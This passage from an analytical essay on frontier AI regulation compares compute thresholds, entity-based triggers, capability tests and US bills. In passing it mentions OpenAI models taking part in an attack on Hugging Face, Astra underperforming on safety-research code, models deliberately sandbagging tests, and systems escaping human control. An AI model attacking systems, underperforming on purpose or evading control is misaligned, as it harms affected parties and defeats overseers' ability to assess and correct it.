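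A pharmaceutical company with $20 billion in revenue and a biology model trained with 2 × 10^23 FLOP would have no duties under any of these laws, because the model is neither general-purpose nor near the compute threshold. If the company also trained frontier models, it would have to publish a framework, but the framework would cover only those models. California and Illinois encourage developers to report serious incidents with other general-purpose models but don't require it, and that request doesn't cover a biology model.

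### Regulating the developer or the model

Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for regulating developers in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They argued that training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do, because developers are gaining more from reasoning and other techniques after pre-training. They preferred a trigger based on the developer, such as a very large yearly budget for AI research. A start-up can confirm from its accounts that it is below such a threshold and therefore exempt, and the threshold doesn't depend on how a particular model was made.

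They also argue that much of the danger arises from how a company works, not from the properties of one model. The events of 2026 support this. More than one OpenAI model took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and the weaknesses lay in the company's test environment and monitoring. METR found faster progress across Anthropic as a whole, which had several internal models. A rule requiring separate checks of each released model could miss both. The state laws partly follow this approach by requiring large developers to cover internal use, security and governance in their frameworks.

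American laws that bind only large developers also depend on the size of the model. They apply to a company only after it has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its duties then concern only models of that size. Replacing the compute threshold with one based on research spending would cover a rich company that develops smaller models with dangerous abilities, but not a small developer with the same model.

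That is the main objection to any developer threshold, because a developer's revenue does not show how dangerous its models are. Revenue measures sales, and a laboratory can pay for a training run entirely with investors' money. The run in the start-up example cost $136 million, little more than a quarter of the revenue at which California's heavier duties begin. Research spending is a better measure, since frontier work is expensive, but it becomes less reliable as the cost of reaching a given capability falls. Both measures miss a criminal group that modifies an open model, because the group needs no revenue or research budget.

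Defenders of these laws can answer that only a few companies were building the most capable models in 2026, and that those companies are large enough to afford audits. This justifies starting with them but not permanently exempting everyone else, and California's legislature has already said it may have to revisit the question.

### Which rules could stop a model

Of the state measures, only SB 1047 would have banned the release of a dangerous model. California's attorney general could have asked a court to enforce the ban without waiting for a disaster. The court would have considered, among other things, the quality of the developer's safety protocol and how it compared with those of developers with similarly powerful models. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 rely on disclosure and fines. New York and Illinois forbid large developers to operate without a disclosure statement, but a company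 can comply by completing the form and paying.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would bar a developer from releasing a system if it refused to take part in the federal tests, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. The government would need to show only that the developer had refused. A developer that cooperated could release its system even if the test results were alarming, unless Congress acted on them.

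The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce directly restrict a frontier model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be present or impending, and it must involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. According to PolicyRisk, an order could cover development and internal use as well as release. The power applies to any developer's frontier models, so small start-ups wouldn't be exempt.

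The developer could demand a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists penalties of up to $10 million a day for each violation, and criminal penalties for wilful violations. It also says that no federal authority could restrict a frontier model on these grounds in any other way.

The FRONTIER Act reverses the burden of proof in the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, under which development waits until scientists agree that it is safe. The Act lets development continue until the government can show that a catastrophe is impending. The government's power to intervene suits a model that has just escaped or begun helping someone build a weapon. It suits a superintelligence much less well, because the clearest evidence of danger might appear only once people could no longer stop the system.

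The orders would also be short. According to PolicyRisk, a provisional order would last about 45 days and a final order generally up to 90, though the Secretary could renew a final order. Holding a model back for a year while researchers worked on an alignment problem would take a provisional order, a final order and three renewals.

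## How well the lines separate dangerous systems from ordinary ones

The European and American laws on frontier AI use training compute, sometimes along with a revenue test, to decide which models they cover. They can cover the dangerous models only if compute tracks risk closely enough. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend the measure, while Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that it will probably fail. All three agree that compute is an uncertain guide to risk, but they disagree about whether it is good enough for an initial filter.

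### Compute as a first filter

Regulators can't examine every model in depth, so Heim and Koessler want an easy way to set most harmless models aside early. Training compute suits this purpose because developers know it in advance and cloud companies can confirm it without seeing the code. It is also harder to game than a benchmark, because developers who cut compute without changing their methods get a less capable model.

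Compute tracks the cost of training as well, so a threshold at 10^25 FLOP or higher would leave out most start-ups and university groups.

The link between compute and danger is indirect. More compute usually lowers a model's prediction error, lower error usually means more ability, and more ability usually means more potential for harm. If each of these three links had a correlation of 0.8, and nothing else connected compute with harm, the correlation between compute and potential for harm would be only about 0.5. Harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself.

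For this reason, Heim and Koessler want to use compute only as an initial filter and tests to determine which safeguards a developer needs. They accept some security measures from the start, as long as the developer may drop them if the model turns out to be harmless.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that frontier language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in those models first. Epoch AI gives this some support by estimating models' training compute from their benchmark scores. Its average error was small compared with the more than fiftyfold range of compute among the tested models, so compute and ability are fairly closely related among models of a similar age. There were large exceptions, such as DeepSeek-v2, which scored like a model trained with 4.6 times its actual compute.

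### Hooker's objections and later evidence

Hooker's main evidence is that small models keep overtaking large ones. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Llama-3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters.

Training compute depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the model, though, so an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 22 times as much text uses as much compute as a 176-billion-parameter one. Some of Hooker's small models may therefore have had more compute than their size suggests. Later models are more direct evidence that a system can be highly capable with relatively little compute. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B came near the frontier in 2025 with about a hundredth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok-3.

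Hooker also doubted that anyone could predict which abilities appear at which scale, partly because researchers often base scaling laws on fewer than 100 models. Writing code was an exception that scaled predictably over ten orders of magnitude. Events in 2026 support this doubt. OpenAI had to test Astra to learn that the model might have reached the company's Critical cyber threshold, and its long-running model failed in ways that existing tests had missed.

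The complaint that nobody had said how to count FLOP is weaker now that the European Commission's 2025 guidelines explain what developers should include. Hooker had asked, for example, how to treat a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each input. The guidelines don't solve the related problem that several models working together can be dangerous, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

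Hooker also argued in 2024 that the thresholds did little about current risks because they covered few existing models or none. That criticism is now out of date, since a year later Epoch AI had found 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP.

Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training compute also looks outdated. They reasoned that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total and doubted that improvements after pre-training could let a model skip several generations of scale. By 2026, OpenAI was planning reinforcement learning runs important enough that holding one back was a major safety decision. OpenAI hasn't published their share of the total, but a rule that leaves out such runs now looks risky. Heim and Koessler may still be right that large models also gain from the new techniques, which would keep large models ahead of small ones.

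Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* objects that a threshold rewards developers for using less compute. This matters most close to the line, where a developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP could cut it by 5% and avoid the stricter European duties with almost the same model. The effect is probably small far above the line, because those runs are so expensive that developers already had good reason to economise.

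### How a fixed number ages

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls better training methods the most widely discussed structural threat to rules based on compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, the time until it falls tenfold is:

years = log(10) / log(r)

The table applies this to a capability that took 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, when the American executive order made that amount its threshold. The last column uses the median reserved price of an H100 in November 2026.

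| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Compute needed after three years | Cost of that compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | $4.2 million |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP | $520,000 |
| 16 times | 0.8 years | 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP | $28,000 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a developer could have reached the capability by the end of 2025 without passing the European line. At the fastest rate, a small university group could afford to reach it a year later.

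The true rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. In 2024 Heim and Koessler found only a few papers on it, and no agreement on which measure of performance to use or when to apply it. Prediction error changes smoothly but is a poor guide to practical abilities. Tests of finished models tend to show larger gains, because they include cheap improvements made after pre-training. Kapoor and Narayanan cited a 44-fold fall in the cost of training an image classifier over seven years. That averages only about 1.7-fold a year, and the rate would be lower still if cheaper chips explained part of the fall.

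The rate may not be constant either. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and that growth in training compute didn't explain the change. If a regulator sets a timetable for lowering the threshold, it could therefore turn out to be too slow.

Lowering the line to keep covering the same capability would also extend the rules to more small developers, who can least afford to comply. Heim and Koessler add that society may learn to cope with a capability, which would justify raising the line.

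Heim and Koessler expected cheaper hardware to add to the pressure on a fixed line, since machine learning chips' performance per dollar had been doubling about every two years. Rental prices haven't followed that trend. They assumed an H100 would rent for $1.80 an hour, which they called optimistic, and the median reserved price in November 2026 was nearly twice that. So far, better methods have been a bigger threat to a fixed line than cheaper hardware.

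### The forecast for 2028

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would pass each threshold. Their method has five steps:

1. They project the total compute used for AI. One source suggested growth of 3.4 times a year and another 6.3 times. They give the lower figure three times as much weight, which produces about 4.1.
2. They assign 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years.
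3. They assume that the largest model takes between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute.
4. They divide the training compute among models of different sizes in the same pattern as between 2017 and 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90% of it.
5. They generate individual models until the compute runs out, count those above each line, and repeat the simulation 1,000 times.

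The table shows the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% range in brackets.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Kumar and Manning also tested a line that stays at one tenth of the compute used to train the largest model so far. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028. The fixed line at 10^25 FLOP would add about 48 new models in 2028, based on the difference between the medians.

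The forecast has held up so far, though on limited evidence. Epoch AI had counted 33 models over the line by mid-2025, already within the range forecast for the end of that year. Adding all 22 of its uncertain cases would bring the total to 55, still within the range. Its list contains no models from 2026, so it offers no check on the later figures.

Two other checks are weaker than they look. The model reproduces the counts for 2020 to 2023, but Kumar and Manning built it with data from those years. Epoch AI's projection of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but both rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models, so errors in it could affect both. Epoch AI's alternative scenarios gave about 10 and 80.

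The forecasts are probably too low, especially for lower thresholds, because the database leaves out many models. Of at least 324 models that Epoch AI thought were above 10^23 FLOP in 2025, only 156 were notable enough to include. On the other hand, European rules don't apply to models that developers offer only outside Europe. The AI Office should therefore use these numbers to judge how fast its workload may grow, not to count the models it will have to supervise.

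### Abilities that training compute leaves out

A model can do better if it calculates for longer when someone uses it. It can reason through more steps, or try a task many times and keep the best attempt. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and a program can recognise success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. Repeated attempts work well for breaking into a computer, because an attacker can easily see whether one worked. The extra attempts don't add to training compute.

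In a 2026 experiment by Chen and colleagues, AI researchers found good alignment methods by making roughly 150 attempts at each problem, all with the same underlying model. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing compute thresholds and found that none imposes a duty based on the compute a model uses when it is run. Epoch AI couldn't use benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of OpenAI's reasoning model o1, because models that use more compute when answering may not follow the usual relationship between scores and training compute.

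Developers can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an analysis by a law firm, argues that a student model could nearly match its teacher while staying below 10^25 FLOP. The AI Act makes this harder by counting the compute used to generate training data, but an example shows how much room remains:

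- A teacher with 500 billion parameters writes a trillion tokens. At about two FLOP per parameter per token, this takes 10^24 FLOP.
- A student with 100 billion parameters trains on ten trillion tokens, including the teacher's. This takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

The total of 7 × 10^24 FLOP is below the line, even if someone else used 10^26 FLOP to train the teacher. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed distillation as one of the main ways to get comparable capabilities with much less compute. Neither source measures how close a student can come to its teacher in dangerous skills. Fenwick also notes that the EU can classify a model on other grounds, such as benchmark results.

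A dangerous system that the lines miss is a more serious problem if its weights are open, because nobody can recall them after release. The largest open-weight model on Epoch AI's list is Llama 3.1-405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Grok-3 used twelve times as much. Compute in the largest runs had been growing about fourfold a year, so open-weight models were about 1.8 years behind in scale. They were less far behind in ability, since DeepSeek-R1 came close to the frontier with about a tenth of Llama's compute.

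Evidence on the gap between open and closed models in 2026 is less exact. Chris Lehane of OpenAI, which mainly sells closed models, predicts that open models will approach today's frontier. If he is right, rules that apply only to the newest closed models would delay the spread of a dangerous skill but not prevent it.

Narrow models are the hardest to catch with a general compute threshold. Epoch AI searched for biology models above 10^25 FLOP and found none. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, and add that data quality matters much more for such tools. A separate threshold for biology might therefore have to be very low, and might still do a poor job of separating dangerous models from ordinary ones.

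The 2023 executive order's biology threshold of 10^23 FLOP shows both difficulties. The protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold, but Hooker saw no clear sign that it was more dangerous than earlier models. A developer could also avoid the threshold by keeping biological sequences to less than half of the training data. Galactica-120B, which had some biological abilities, would probably have been exempt for this reason.

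ESM3 is a language model for biology trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that it counts as general-purpose and that the Commission could individually designate it as posing systemic risk. The Commission would have to accept that a biology model can match the most advanced general-purpose models, and this approach would probably help only with models as well known as ESM3.

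### Testing for capability

Capability thresholds avoid many of these problems, because a test of hacking or biological skill can cover a distilled or specialised model as well as a large one. They also stay useful for longer, because they are tied to the dangerous skill.

Capability tests produce results only after training and can understate what a model can do. Heim and Koessler note that companies can choose favourable tests and that a model might deliberately underperform. Tests can also miss a capability by chance. If a model succeeds at an attack 5% of the time, a tester who makes 20 attempts has a 36% chance of seeing no success at all. An attacker who later makes 200 attempts is almost certain to succeed.

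The way a task is presented can also change the result. OpenAI found that Astra did worse on code that looked like safety research. A regulator who tested it only on that code would have underestimated the model, whatever the reason it did worse.

Tests also become too easy, as Astra's perfect score on a benchmark for exploiting known flaws showed. METR had a similar problem measuring models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached that level.

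Such a test still works for a low threshold. A model that reliably completes 16-hour tasks has clearly passed a line at eight hours. But if the legal line were 40 hours, METR's tasks couldn't show which side the newest models were on. Regulators would need harder tests before the models arrived, and those would take longer to build and to check against human performance.

### Combining the measures

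Suppose 100 models exceed the compute threshold in the first of Heim and Koessler's two stages, and five of them are dangerous. If testers in the second stage recognise 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of the harmless ones, on average 14 models will face strict duties and about 85 harmless ones will avoid them. The testers will miss an average of 0.5 dangerous models.

If another three dangerous models are below the threshold, nobody tests them, so better tests can prevent only a small share of the misses. Regulators would have to find those three through a lower threshold, reports from users and researchers, or separate rules for areas such as biology.

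Another option is effective compute, which adjusts training compute to account for better methods. If a new method needs a quarter as much compute for the same result, a run of 10^25 FLOP using that method counts as 4 × 10^25. Heim and Koessler advise against using effective compute in regulation for now because it lacks several advantages of unadjusted training compute.

| Measure | Known before training | Outsiders can check it | How well it follows danger |
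|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, as an estimate | Fairly easily | Loosely |
| Effective compute | Only as an unreliable forecast | With difficulty | As well as the performance test behind it |
| Capability tests | Only as an unreliable forecast | With difficulty | Better, but still imperfectly |

Hooker would rank models on an index of several measures, including tests for particular dangers. If regulators average the scores, they could miss a dangerous specialised model. Suppose a biology model scores 95 on designing dangerous proteins and 10 on each of nine other skills. Its average is 18.5, well below that of a mediocre general model that scores 40 on everything. A rule meant to catch specialised models should apply to any model that scores very high on a dangerous skill, whatever its average.

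### Lines that move

Hooker would apply closer scrutiny to the top 5% to 10% of models each year, possibly with separate groups for general and specialised ones. This gives regulators a steadier workload and doesn't require them to predict next year's technology. But the number of models they scrutinise depends on which ones they rank. The top 10% of 50 large models is five, but if developers also register 450 small ones, it becomes 50.

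A line tied to the largest model avoids that problem but can move suddenly. Grok-3 used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so a line at a tenth of the largest model's compute would have moved to 4.6 × 10^25. Of the 25 models for which Epoch AI gives a number, only six would have remained above it, and GPT-4o would have been just below. One company's unusually large training run can therefore exempt many competitors' models from the rules without making those models any safer.

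Kumar and Manning describe a version that would fix the line for three months at a time, so that developers know which rules apply to them. They also say the choice between fixed and relative lines depends on the source of the danger. A relative line makes sense for new abilities, which will probably appear first in the largest models. It does little about a known dangerous skill that is becoming cheaper to develop. Regulators could cover both by using a relative compute line for frontier models and fixed capability thresholds for skills such as hacking.

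### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes a different kind of capability line in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He considers systems most dangerous when they are highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once, and would apply stricter rules to systems that are strong in more of these respects. A program that predicts protein shapes can be extremely good at its task without being general or autonomous. An AI agent able to run a company would need all three qualities.

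This would protect many useful tools better than a compute threshold does, since a large model without much autonomy could face lighter rules than a smaller agent. It also addresses the worry about superintelligence more directly than a list of separate skills does, because a system that escapes human control would probably need all three qualities.

Lines based on generality and autonomy work less well against misuse. MegaSyn, the drug-design program that also proposed toxic molecules, was a narrow tool, and people supplied its aim. A chatbot can also become more autonomous after release, without retraining, if a company connects it to a browser, a bank account and a program that keeps giving it new tasks. Regulators would therefore have to assess the whole system, and reassess it whenever someone changed it.

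Aguirre's plan still uses compute as a backstop. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares proposals for international agreements, lists his limits as a ban above 10^27 FLOP of training or 10^20 FLOP per second, with regulation starting at 10^25 FLOP and 10^18 FLOP per second. The upper speed limit equals about 100,000 H100s at their peak 16-bit speed. A speed limit can restrict heavy computation when a system is used, which training thresholds don't cover.

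Four of the eight proposals in the same comparison specify a training limit, and their bans start anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference. These limits reflect different views of the danger and different safety margins, since no experiment has established the level at which training becomes unacceptably risky.

### The missing figures on compliance costs

Sparing small developers is one of the main reasons for having a line, but neither Heim and Koessler nor Hooker gives measured compliance costs for them. Heim and Koessler infer from the price of training that their threshold spares small firms. That price shows who can afford a large training run, but not what a safety framework, an audit or a set of tests would cost.

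The size of the burden could change where the line should go. If compliance cost $500,000 per model, whatever the model's size, it would add about 4% to the cost of renting chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP at November 2026 prices. It would add 44% at 10^24 FLOP and more than 400% at 10^23. A short notification costing $2,000 would add less than 2% even at 10^23 FLOP.

Regulators could start collecting real figures on compliance costs. The AI Office, for example, could ask developers how many staff hours they spend on each duty and what they pay outside testers. Companies have a reason to exaggerate, so it would need invoices and time records as well as estimates. It would also have to ask developers who stayed just below the line whether they had changed their plans to avoid the rules, because the costs of doing so won't appear in any compliance budget.
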